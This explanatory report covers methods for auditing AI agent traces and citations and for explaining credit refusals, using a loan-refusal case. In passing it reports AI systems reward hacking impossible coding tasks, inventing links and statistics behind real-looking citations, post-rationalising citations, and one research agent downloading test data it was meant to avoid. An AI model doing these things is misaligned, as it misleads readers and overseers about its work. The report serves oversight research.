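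On TRAIL the improvement looks much larger. Madvil and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge each span separately and added checks on the run as a whole. Humans had also marked 82% of the spans it flagged in the information-search traces and 86% of those it flagged in the software traces. When the same model read each trace in one go, the figures were 29% and 7%.

These percentages ignore errors the system failed to flag, so a system that reported one obvious error and missed nine others would score 100%. The researchers work for Deepchecks, whose product they tested, and they criticise the labels they used. Still, the gap between the two ways of using the same model is large enough that a reviewer probably should not paste a long trace into a chat window and ask what went wrong.

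Methods that do poorly on single runs can still be useful across many runs. In the Magentic-One runs, all of Zhang and colleagues' reading methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. Reading the whole log at once also came within five steps of the mistaken step 43% of the time, which can narrow down the part of the trace a person needs to read.

### Separate checks on one trace

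An automated reader can also ask several narrow questions about a trace. Nag, Sachita and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAudit*, built a tool that does this after a run has finished. It makes ten checks and gives each a score from 0 to 100 and a separate confidence value. Four of them concern tools, and the loan case shows how they divide the work:

| What went wrong | Check that should catch it |
|---|---|
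| The agent never called the income tool | Tool selection |
| The agent requested only August | Tool invocation |
| The database returned the wrong income | Tool correctness |
| The tool returned €3,200, but the letter gave another figure | Tool faithfulness |

The other six checks cover the user's instruction, the plan, memory, the model's safety reasoning, resistance to attacks, and departures from the expected sequence. Some checks compare values directly, and others use a language model as judge. Another module uses the ten results to identify the main cause of a failure and any secondary causes.

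AgentAudit also combines the scores into a weighted average, which it caps at 30 if security, tool faithfulness or the sequence check scores below 30. The cap stops nine good scores from hiding a very low one, but a reviewer looking for a fault still needs the separate scores.

There is little evidence that the tool finds the right cause. Nag and colleagues ran five models on nine tasks, once each, and did not compare the causes the tool named with human labels. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all 45 runs, including its own, and received the highest average score, 95.1. Some results are hard to reconcile. On a trip-planning task with no attack in it, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 90, yet the tool classified its behaviour as "Unsafe_Compliance", the label for carrying out a malicious instruction.

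The tool also needs the correct result of every tool call, which its test environments store. A lender could write down which tools the agent should call and with what arguments, because the lender's policy determines them. But it has no list of applicants' true incomes, so it would have to check any income figure a tool returns against payslips.

### Auditors that answer questions

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that carries out computational research over many rounds and lets reviewers question its trace in conversation. The system saves the agents' messages and results after every query and keeps a history of changes to the code. An audit agent can search this record and answer questions such as which analysis a claim rests on. In its read-only form, the audit agent cannot alter or rerun anything.

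To test this, the researchers took 50 claims from a research report and corrupted 25 of them, for instance by changing a number or deleting a caveat. They repeated this with five different selections. An auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol labeled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. Its F1 score was 0.965 with the trace and 0.268 without it. F1 combines the share of flagged claims that were corrupted with the share of corrupted claims that the auditor flagged.

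An auditor that flagged all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the low figure probably means that the model flagged few claims when it had no trace. That would be sensible, since most of the changes were impossible to detect from the report alone. The high figure is impressive, but half of the claims were false, far more than a reviewer would normally expect. When errors are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real findings. The test also checks claims only against the record, so a claim based on bad research can still pass.

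The way the trace was organised affected how well auditors did. The same kind of auditor did worse on traces from two other research systems. In one of them, a report gave data coverage as 58.7% when the true figure was 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the relevant summary pointed to another file for the true figure instead of including it.

The researchers also tested whether audit agents help people. They inserted 36 errors into a paper written by an AI system and gave eight participants an hour to find errors in it.

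| | Paper and code only (4 people) | With the trace and an audit agent (4 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Findings that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

Queen and colleagues describe this as finding 14 times as many errors. The ratio is correct, but the four people without an audit agent found only one error between them, and those with an agent still missed about nine errors in ten. The group without an agent was also barred from using any AI tools, so the study cannot show how much of the benefit came from the trace and how much from having an AI assistant. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same assistant and only one group the trace.

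The sessions show why a person should stay involved. One participant doubted an error the audit agent had reported and pointed to a figure in the paper, and the agent withdrew its claim. In another session, an audit agent found the round in which DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data it was supposed to avoid. The researchers went back to the checkpoint before that round and continued with stricter controls.

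### The auditor's own context

An automated auditor's findings can depend on what else it has read. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) studied this in October 2026 with Petri, a tool for finding bad behaviour in models. In Petri, an auditor model invents a situation and plays it out with the model under test, rather than reading a finished trace. Judge models then score the resulting behaviour from 1 to 10.

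The clearest effects were on reward hacking, which here means completing an impossible coding task through an unintended workaround. When Grok 4.5 was the auditor, giving it a real codebase for inspiration lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 for one tested model and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. Transcripts of the tested model's earlier behaviour raised the average score, from 1.7 to 6.1 with GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor and Grok 4.5 under test.

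The auditor apparently benefited mainly from a description of what to look for, rather than from learning the tested model's weaknesses from the transcripts. Most of the effect remained when the researchers supplied only the abstract of the paper behind the related benchmark instead of the transcripts. The effect of the transcripts also disappeared when the researchers described reward hacking in different terms, and neither the transcripts nor the abstract had a consistent effect on the two other behaviours they studied.

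The results may not apply directly to auditors that read traces, but some evidence suggests that these auditors are sensitive in the same way. GPT-4o scored 25.5% on the short Who&When runs when it was given the right answer to the task, and 15.3% when it was not. But on the Magentic-One runs, it did slightly better without the answer. A lender that uses an automated auditor should therefore record which model it used, with what instructions and documents, and try more than one setup before concluding that there is no fault.

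### Opened is not the same as used

Slater and colleagues saw their auditors spend several steps looking through the material, but could not tell whether this affected what the auditors did next. A reviewer of the loan agent would have the same problem if the trace showed that the agent opened clause 4.2 and then refused the application. The agent may have applied the clause, or it may have opened it routinely and refused for another reason. Either way, the trace would contain the same tool calls in the same order, and any reasoning text between them is only the model's own account.

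The order of events can sometimes rule out an influence. If the agent opened the clause only after sending the refusal, that call cannot have affected the decision. But a missing call does not prove that the clause had no influence, because the lender may have copied its text into the agent's instructions. To find out whether the clause mattered, someone has to change it and rerun the case. Until then, the reviewer should write that the agent opened clause 4.2 before refusing, not that it refused because of the clause.

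## Attaching sources to claims and checking them

The refusal letter in the loan case cites clause 4.2 of the lender's Credit Policy, but it doesn't show how the agent produced the citation. The agent may have read the clause and then written the sentence, or written the sentence first and then searched for a clause to support it. The letter would look the same either way, so what a reviewer can conclude from a citation depends partly on how the agent produced it.

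### How agents come to cite

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's context before the model writes its answer. The model then marks its claims with the numbers of the passages that supposedly support them. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes this process in Command R+, a model Cohere trained for such tasks. The model first predicts which of the retrieved documents are relevant and which it should cite. It then writes an answer without citations, followed by a version with them. So even a model that had the documents in its context may attach citations to sentences it has already written.

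Other systems find citations only after the model has answered, by searching for documents that match each claim. Some do this even when the model saw retrieved documents before answering, and the later search ignores the earlier one. These citations may be correct, but they can't show what the model relied on, because they were found after the answer was written.

A third method is to have the provider's interface return exact passages. For example, Anthropic's Citations API returns references that identify the cited text down to the character, according to *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026). If software copies the passage from the file, the model cannot misquote it. But an exact quotation can still mislead without the text around it, for instance if the previous sentence restricts a rule to certain customers. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues,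 2026) compared verbatim extracts with the full documents in two research systems and found that 3.8% of the extracts in one system and 6.4% in the other had lost context that the reader needed.

### Finding influential passages by removing them

All three methods produce a passage meant to support the claim. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) aims to find the passages that led the model to make the claim, which may be different. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, a search for supporting passages may find nothing, but a search for causes should find the misread sentence.

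Their method deletes parts of the context and measures whether the model becomes less likely to write the same response. The simplest way to do this, known as leave-one-out, is to delete one passage at a time, but that takes a separate run of the model for each passage. *AttriBoT* (2024) looks for cheaper approximations. ContextCite deletes random groups of passages instead:

1. Split the context C into d sources, usually sentences.
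2. Draw a random list v of zeros and ones, with one number per source, and delete every source that has a zero.
3. Compute the probability that the model would write the original response R to the question Q with what remains of the context: f(v) = p(R | Ablate(C, v), Q).
4. Convert this probability to log-odds, g(v) = ln(f(v) / (1 − f(v))). A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, whereas log-odds can take any value, which makes it easier to fit a linear formula.
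5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new random lists.
6. Fit the formula ĝ(v) = b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d to the results, using Lasso, a form of regression that sets many small weights to zero.
7. Take each weight wⱼ as the score of source j.

To explain a single sentence of the response, the researchers use the probability of that sentence given everything the model had written before it.

Suppose two sentences in the context give the same sales figure. The model repeats the figure with a probability of 0.9 if the context includes at least one of them, and 0.1 if it includes neither. In log-odds, these are about 2.2 and −2.2. Deleting either sentence alone doesn't change the probability, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, although the model depends on them. Across all four combinations of keeping and deleting the two sentences, the average log-odds is 2.2 when the first sentence is present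 and 0 when it is absent, so its weight is 2.2 (slightly less after Lasso shrinks it), and the second sentence gets the same weight. The linear formula still isn't exact, because it predicts a drop when only one sentence is deleted, and there is none.

Lasso helps because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, the context had 98 sentences, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed only 32 runs to find the two that mattered most. In tests on two small models and three datasets, the method with 32 runs matched or beat the alternatives, including one that adds up the model's attention weights. An agent that had followed malicious instructions hidden in a document would be unlikely to cite them, but when the researchers planted such instructions, the method ranked them as the most influential passage more than 95% of the time.

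This method gives the most information of the four about where a claim came from, but it needs dozens of extra runs and the probability the model assigns to a fixed piece of text. A lender that rents its model may not be able to get that probability. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) continues the search for a simple proxy that predicts the effect of removing a source. Removing sources also tests only the text in the model's context at one step. If the clause influenced the agent's plan ten steps earlier, removing it from the final step might have no effect.

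### Four checks, applied to clause 4.2

A reviewer can check any citation by asking whether the source exists and opens, whether it is on the subject, whether it supports the claim, and whether the agent used it. Each check usually takes more effort than the one before, and a citation that fails the first doesn't need the others.

| Check | What the reviewer does with clause 4.2 | What could be wrong |
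|---|---|---|
| It exists and opens | Opens the version of the Credit Policy in force on the day of the refusal | The policy has no clause 4.2, or its numbering has changed |
| It is on the subject | Looks at what the clause regulates | The clause is about something else, such as how long a loan may run |
| It supports the claim | Compares the clause with each part of the claim | The clause sets another percentage, counts income or payments differently, or covers another kind of loan |
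| The agent used it | Changes the clause and reruns the application | The agent gives the same reason as before |

The applicant can't carry out even the first check until the lender supplies the policy.

For the third check, the reviewer has to separate the claims in the letter. The clause can support the claim that a 40% limit exists and applies to this loan, but not the €3,200 or the €1,150, which have no citation. A reader who sees a reference at the end of a paragraph with many figures may assume that it covers all of them.

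The fourth check requires access to the system. The reviewer could replace the limit in the clause with 45% and run the same application again. The applicant's ratio is 43.75%, so an agent that takes its limit from the clause should now approve the loan. If it still refuses and mentions 40%, it got that number from somewhere else. Because runs vary, the reviewer should repeat the test several times with each version of the clause.

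### Citation precision and recall

To judge a long report, a reviewer needs to summarise many such checks. Researchers usually use two measures:

citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

citation recall = claims that their citations support / all claims that need a citation

Suppose an agent writes a report with ten claims that need a citation:

- Claims 1 to 5 have one citation each, and all five citations support their claims.
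- Claim 6 has two citations. One supports the claim, and the other is irrelevant.
- Claims 7 and 8 have one citation each, and neither supports its claim.
- Claims 9 and 10 have no citation.

Six of the report's nine citations support their claims, so precision is 67%. Six of the ten claims have support, so recall is 60%.

If the agent deletes the three bad citations, precision rises to 100% and recall stays at 60%. A reader who checks the remaining links will find no errors, but four claims still have no support. If the agent kept only its safest citation, precision would also be 100%, but recall would fall to 10%.

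An agent can also improve its precision by citing things nobody doubts. Wallat and colleagues describe an answer to a question about how long a character in the novel *The Choice* was in a coma. It had five citations for the fact that *The Choice* is a novel, which the reader already knew, and none for the coma lasting three months. If the agent in the ten-claim example added six correct citations of this kind, its precision would rise from 67% to 80% (12 of 15) without supporting any further claim.

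### Links that never existed

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, measured how often citations contain dead links. They tested links automatically and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. An archived copy showed that the page had once existed, and they counted dead links without one as invented.

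They applied this to ten models and research agents that had answered questions from *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a set of 100 demanding research tasks. Between 5.4% and 18.5% of each system's links were dead, and between 3.0% and 13.3% were apparently invented. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rates on both measures and gave the most links, 113 per question. OpenAI's research agent gave 41 links per question, of which only 3.5% were apparently invented, and most of its dead links had once worked.

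For four OpenAI models with ordinary web search, the archive had no copy of any dead link. This suggests the models sometimes made up addresses instead of copying them from search results, though Rao and colleagues couldn't inspect the systems to confirm it.

They describe their figures for invented links as lower bounds, which is doubtful because a real page that disappeared before the archive copied it also counts as invented. They also excluded pages that blocked automated visitors, most of which worked in a real browser.

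In a second test, three models answered questions written by experts in 32 fields. All three did relatively poorly in medicine. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 17.4% of links in healthcare and medicine were dead, compared with 4.0% in mathematics.

Dead links are fairly easy to fix. The same three models used a small program that tests links to correct their own citations on 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of the links, mostly because of paywalls and blocked access. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the program but kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged.

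If a lender's agent cites only an internal policy, the lender could prevent citations to nonexistent clauses by limiting the agent to clauses in the policy file. Checking whether a cited clause supports the claim is harder to automate.

### Working links and unsupported facts

Rao and colleagues report that one of the first large audits of AI search engines, by Liu, Zhang and Liang in 2023, found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. Two years later, Du and colleagues found that four commercial research agents cited pages that supported their statements 78% to 90% of the time. The two studies counted different things, so the higher figures may not reflect progress.

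In 2026, Onweller and colleagues at the consultancy PwC tested 14 models on 130 research questions. Their software extracted each claim with its citation and downloaded the cited page. It then applied the first three checks, using a language model as judge for the second and third. The table shows the results for eight of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is on the subject | Page supports the facts |
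|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Links from the commercial models almost always lead to a working page, usually on the right subject, so a reader who checks only that will think the citations are much better than they are. Newer models weren't necessarily more accurate. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2. All three companies have since released newer models.

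Some design choices probably lowered the scores. The software assigned a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, although the citation may have applied only to the last one. The judge also had to fail citations in uncertain cases. For the check on subject matter, it read only the first 5,000 characters of each page. If the same limit applied to the check on facts, a claim based on a figure further down the page would have counted as unsupported.

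#### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also tested two of the models with limits ranging from 2 to 150 tool calls. With 2 calls, the cited pages supported the facts in 78.6% of GPT-5.4's citations. This fell to 45.9% with 10 calls and 16.7% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6 declined less, from 80.0% with 2 calls to 57.9% with 150. The average drop for the two models was 42 percentage points, yet at every setting at least 92% of links worked and led to a page on the right subject.

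The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they combine many passages. More searching may also lead to more specific claims, which are harder to support than general ones. The effect appears in both models, so its direction is fairly convincing, but its size is less certain. GPT-5.4 scored 47.7% in the main test, where the leading models made 73 to 211 tool calls, but only about 36% when limited to 70 or 100 calls. The sudden fall to 16.7% may therefore be partly chance.

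A long list of references is not evidence that a report is well supported. Someone reviewing an agent's research may get a more reliable answer by asking a narrower question than by telling the agent to search more.

### Which component introduced the mistake

Research agents often consist of several components, each with its own model calls. A searcher summarises web pages, a researcher turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. By the time a claim reaches the report, several components may have rewritten it, and its citation may have been lost or changed.

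Hirsch and colleagues developed a way to find the component responsible, and tested it in 2026 on three leading open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. They compare each sentence with the text its component received, which takes far less reading than checking it against every source on the web. A judge model works through these steps:

1. It looks for passages in the component's input that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the component made something up.
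2. It sets aside the passages that had no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the component relied on uncited material.
3. It checks the sentence's own citations. If there are none, or if they don't cover the passages the sentence needs, the component failed to pass them on.

If the sentence passes, the fault must come from an earlier step. The judge then repeats the test on the component that wrote the supporting passage, and continues until it finds an error or reaches an original document.

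Citation recall in the final reports was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's reports, 52.6% in MS-Agent's and all of them in TrajectoryKit's. But in AI-Q, the researcher component made mistakes in 70.8% of its sentences and the orchestrator in only 30.9%. Many of the researcher's bad sentences presumably never reached the final report, while the orchestrator's went straight into it. A developer who tested each component separately would probably have tried to fix the researcher first, even though the orchestrator introduced most of the errors in the final reports.

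The type of error also matters. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were inventions. In the rest, the component had the information but lost the citation or relied on material that never had one, so the claim may be true but the reader can't check it. In TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, 95% of the errors were inventions. Its orchestrator often made up a precise statistic and cited a source that didn't contain it. This is probably the worst kind of error for a reader in a hurry, because a precise number with a reference looks especially well researched.

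Components that worked on one document at a time were the most reliable. When MS-Agent's searcher summarised a single page, 0.9% of its sentences contained a mistake, compared with 62.0% for AI-Q's searcher, which summarised all the results of a query together.

Hirsch and colleagues used this finding to improve AI-Q. In one version, they gave the orchestrator short extracts from single documents instead of the researcher's notes. In another, they told it not to use uncited information. Each change alone raised recall from about 65% to 70%. The standard errors were around four percentage points, so the improvement could be partly due to chance, but both changes are easy enough to try anyway.

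### Why scores from different benchmarks can't be compared

| Study | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) | Sentences that their citations fully support | 51.5% |
| Du and colleagues (2025) | Distinct pairs of a statement and a cited page in which the page supports the statement | 78% to 90% for four research agents |
| Onweller and colleagues (2026) | Pairs of a sentence and a citation in which the page supports the facts | 39% to 77% for 11 commercial models |
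| Hirsch and colleagues (2026) | Sentences needing a citation that the cited documents support | 7% to 59% for three open-source systems |

The studies in this table used different measures, so their scores don't establish a rise from 2023 to 2025 or a collapse in 2026. The first and last studies measured recall, and the second and third measured something close to precision. The ten-claim report above could score 67%, 60% or 100% depending on the measure and on whether the agent had removed its bad citations. For AI-Q, Hirsch and colleagues measured a precision of 87.6% and a recall of 64.5% on the same 50 tasks.

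Studies that use the same measure can treat difficult cases differently. Du and colleagues merged statements that reported the same fact from the same page, so a correct fact repeated five times counted once. Onweller and colleagues downloaded pages again after the agent had finished, when some were no longer available. Hirsch and colleagues used the copies stored in the trace, which show what the agent received.

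One decision about how to count links can change a model's dead-link rate substantially. GPT-5.1 often cites Reddit, which limits automated visits. Rao and colleagues spot-checked some of the Reddit links by hand and counted all of them as working, which put the model's dead-link rate at 8.5%. If they had counted the Reddit links as dead, the rate would have been 26.7%.

The studies also used different models and questions, so a lender choosing an agent would learn little from comparing scores across papers. The lender would do better to test all the candidates on its own documents, with the same rules and judge.

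### How far to trust a model as judge

These studies use language models to judge whether a cited page supports a claim, because checking thousands of pages by hand is impractical. The reported error rates therefore include errors made by those judging models.

Hirsch and colleagues measured how often their judge, GPT-5 mini, agreed with people. Two people independently labelled each of 50 sentences from AI-Q, choosing among six labels, and a third settled any disagreement. The judge chose the same label as the people in 76% of cases. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

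κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The reported kappa of 0.62 implies an expected agreement of about 37%. Kappa between the two people was 0.71 before the third became involved. The judge therefore came fairly close to the level of agreement between trained people, but with only 50 sentences, its true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 88%.

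There is less evidence that the other judges are accurate. Onweller and colleagues adjusted theirs after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they don't report how often it was right. Du and colleagues recruited more than 70 annotators for their main comparison with human judgement, but it tested the scoring of report quality, not the decisions about citations. Judges can also be biased towards text from their own model family, which could distort a study's ranking of models from competing companies.

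Errors by the judge can make a good system look worse than it is. Suppose 90% of an agent's citations support their claims, and the judge is right 90% of the time about both good and bad citations. It will approve 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the citations, and half of those it rejects will be good.

So a judge is more useful for deciding what a person should read than for making the final decision. A reviewer can open every citation the judge rejects, along with a random sample of those it accepts. When there is only one citation, as with the refused loan, someone should simply read the clause.

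### Correct citations for answers already reached

A citation can pass the first three checks and still fail the fourth. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the model had retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document helped cause the statement. A model asked for the capital of Germany can probably answer "Berlin" from its training and then cite a retrieved page that happens to agree. The researchers call this post-rationalisation. The citation is correct, but the reader cannot see that the page did not influence the answer.

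To look for this behaviour, the researchers had Command R+ answer real questions using five Wikipedia passages for each. They took a short phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. The bare phrase added no new information, so they reasoned that if the model now cited that document, it was probably just matching words.

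The phrase reappeared in 63% to 70% of the new answers. When the researchers had added it to a random document, the model cited that document for the phrase in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% for documents that the model had considered relevant but not cited before, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

Wallat and colleagues summarise this by saying that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but the experiment doesn't support such a general figure. It measured how often one model from 2024 cited a certain kind of document after the researchers planted a phrase in it, which is little evidence of how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. Adding the phrase also changed the model's input, so the model may sometimes have relied on the altered document. The researchers acknowledge their limited evidence and call for tests on more models. The result does show that a model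 can choose a citation because the words match, even when the document gives no reason to believe the claim.

Whether this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. To verify that the lender has a 40% limit, a reader can open clause 4.2 and check, and it doesn't matter when the agent found the clause.

But the citation can mislead an applicant who wants to know why the agent refused the loan. If the agent decided for another reason and then found a clause that fitted, the cited rule is real but did not affect the decision. The applicant might spend months paying off debts to get below 40% and be refused again. Citations can also mislead readers who want a balanced answer, because an agent that searches only for support has no reason to report passages that contradict its answer.

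The origin of a claim also matters when the source changes. Suppose the lender raises the limit in clause 4.2. An agent that reads the clause before deciding will apply the new limit from the next application on. An agent that got the old figure elsewhere, such as from an example in its instructions, may keep refusing people at 40% and citing the clause. Its earlier citations were correct, so a reviewer who checked only whether the clause supported them would have had no warning.

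## Producing an explanation of a decision

How a deployer can explain a decision depends largely on what makes the decision, so the deployer should choose a method of explanation before deployment. If the agent applies the 40% limit, it can take repeated tests to find out whether it took the figure from clause 4.2 or from an example in its instructions. If an ordinary program applies the limit instead, anyone with access to the program can look up the figure.

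A deployer has four main ways to produce an explanation. A readable rule or small model can make the decision and serve as its own explanation. If a more complex model decides, the deployer can use feature attribution or counterfactual explanations, the two techniques that the Dutch draft discusses, or ask the language model for a self-explanation.

A self-explanation is easy to produce, and it can cover evidence that doesn't fit in a table, such as a letter about a long illness. But the lender still has to test whether it matches how the decision was made. Attributions and counterfactuals have a firmer basis because they are calculated from the model's outputs, although whoever sets up the calculation has a good deal of influence over the result.

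### Dividing the refusal among its factors

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), from the American bank Wells Fargo, presents a way to attribute a refusal to its factors. The method compares the refused applicant with a reference applicant whom the model would accept, and divides the difference between their scores among the factors.

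In the loan case, the score is the debt ratio. Suppose the reference applicant earns €4,000, has existing payments of €800 and asks for the same €250 loan. This person's ratio is 26.25%, so the lender has to explain a rise of 17.5 points to 43.75%. It needs the ratio for every combination of the two incomes and the two levels of debt:

| | Existing payments €800 | Existing payments €1,150 |
|---|---|---|
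| Income €4,000 | 26.25% | 35.00% |
| Income €3,200 | 32.81% | 43.75% |

The effect of income depends on whether it changes before or after existing debt payments. Lowering income to €3,200 adds 6.56 points while the payments are still €800, but 8.75 points once they are €1,150. The Shapley value is the average effect over all possible orders, which gives income 7.66 points. Raising the payments adds 8.75 points before income changes and 10.94 points afterwards, so their share is 9.84 points. The two shares add up to the 17.5 points.

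Lloyd Shapley published the general formula in 1953 as a way to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all factors, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out factor i. In the loan case, v(S) is the ratio when the factors in S have the refused applicant's values and the others have the reference applicant's. The fraction is the share of orders in which the factors in S, and no others, change before factor i. With two factors, each fraction is one half.

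*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proved that only Shapley values combine three properties: the shares add up to the result, a missing factor gets nothing, and a factor's share never falls when the model changes so that the factor contributes more. The paper's method, SHAP, starts from the model's average prediction instead of one reference applicant. An exact calculation needs 4 results for two factors, 8 for three and more than a million for twenty, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample.

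Even exact shares are easy to misread. The new loan gets zero points because both people asked for €250, so its size does not explain the difference between them. The refused applicant would still have passed by asking for €130.

### How the reference changes the answer

The lender could instead choose a reference applicant with an income of €5,000 and existing payments of €1,000, who also asks for €250. This applicant's ratio is 25%, close to that of the earlier reference, but income now accounts for 14.91 of the 18.75 points and existing debt for only 3.84. As with American adverse action notices, the main reason depends on the comparison the lender chooses.

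In realistic credit models, the main reason given for a low score can also depend on whom the applicant is compared with. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes a simulated applicant who had recently missed payments and was using 53% of their available revolving credit, such as credit cards. When the applicant was compared with a broad group of people who had only just passed, the main reason was the missed payments. When the applicant was compared with people who had passed despite payment histories more like the applicant's, and who used 27% of their credit on average, the main reason was the applicant's credit use.

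Nair and colleagues list several possible references to compare an applicant with. Lenders commonly use an applicant with the best or nearly the best value on every factor, but Nair and colleagues find a typical value, such as the median, more reasonable. A lender could also use the nearest point at which the model would accept the applicant. SHAP uses the average prediction, but *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that perhaps no possible applicant would receive that prediction, which can make it an odd reference.

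The best reference group depends on the applicant's question. According to *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021), people who have been turned down typically want to know what led to the result so that they can reverse it, which calls for comparing them with similar people who were accepted. A lender should choose the group in advance and record it with each explanation. Otherwise an employee could try several groups and keep the most convenient reason.

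A factor's share of the score also differs from what it reveals about risk. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of two entries in a credit record that report the same missed payment. Once the lender has read one, the other adds no information about whether the applicant will repay, even if the model gives points for both.

#### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a decision without a reference applicant. LIME creates many altered copies of the application, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The factors with the largest coefficients count as the most important. For small changes to the refused applicant's figures, the formula would lower the ratio by about 1.4 points for each extra €100 of income and raise it by about 3.1 points for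 each extra €100 of payments.

These figures hold only for small changes. For an income of €4,000, the formula predicts a fall of 10.9 points, but the ratio falls by 8.75. Nair and colleagues therefore consider LIME unsuitable for explaining a refusal when the accepted applicant differs greatly from the refused one. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that the random copies add some uncertainty too. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME can produce Shapley values if it weights the copies in one particular way, but not with its usual settings.

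### The smallest change that flips the decision

A refused applicant may care more about what to do next than about how much each factor contributed to the refusal. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling people the smallest change to their data that would have led to a different decision. This doesn't require describing how the model works internally. By the agent's figures, the loan would pass if the new payment were €130 or less. A higher income or lower existing payments would also be enough, so the lender has at least three correct explanations to choose from.

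To find the smallest change, software needs a measure of distance. Wachter and colleagues search for altered data x′ that minimise

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the applicant's real data, f is the model and y′ is the desired result. The software raises λ until the model's result is close enough to y′. For the distance d, they suggest dividing the change in each factor by how much that factor typically varies, and adding up the results:

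d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD stands for median absolute deviation. To calculate it for income, the lender finds the distance between each applicant's income and the median income, then takes the median of those distances.

Suppose the MAD is €300 for existing payments and €100 for new payments. The table shows the distance to each of the three answers at two lenders whose applicants' incomes vary by different amounts.

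| Change needed | In euros | Distance if the MAD of income is €900 | Distance if the MAD of income is €600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise income to €3,500 | 300 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Cut existing payments to €1,030 | 120 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Cut the new payment to €130 | 120 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

One lender would tell the applicant to earn more, and the other would say to pay off debts. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that the scales used to compare such changes reflect the lender's data and ignore how hard each change would be for the person. Asking for a smaller loan is last in the table, but it is the only one of the three changes the applicant could make the same day.

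A poor measure of distance can also produce impossible counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues trained a small model to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. When they measured distance without adjusting for the variables' different scales, some of the counterfactuals had earlier grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6.

Wachter and colleagues often recommend giving several counterfactuals so that the applicant can pick a feasible one, but there can be a great many. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) divides counterfactuals into necessary reasons, which are short but may not exist in a given case, and sufficient reasons, which always exist but can be numerous.

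#### Changes nobody can make and factors nobody mentions

People can't control some factors, such as age, and others, such as length of employment, grow only with time. Barocas and colleagues warn that if the advice leaves out such factors to be more helpful, the applicant might believe the decision depended on things they could change, when it really depended on something like race. The Finnish applicant who would have got his loan as a woman could have received advice to earn more. That advice might even have been correct, but he would never have learned about the discrimination.

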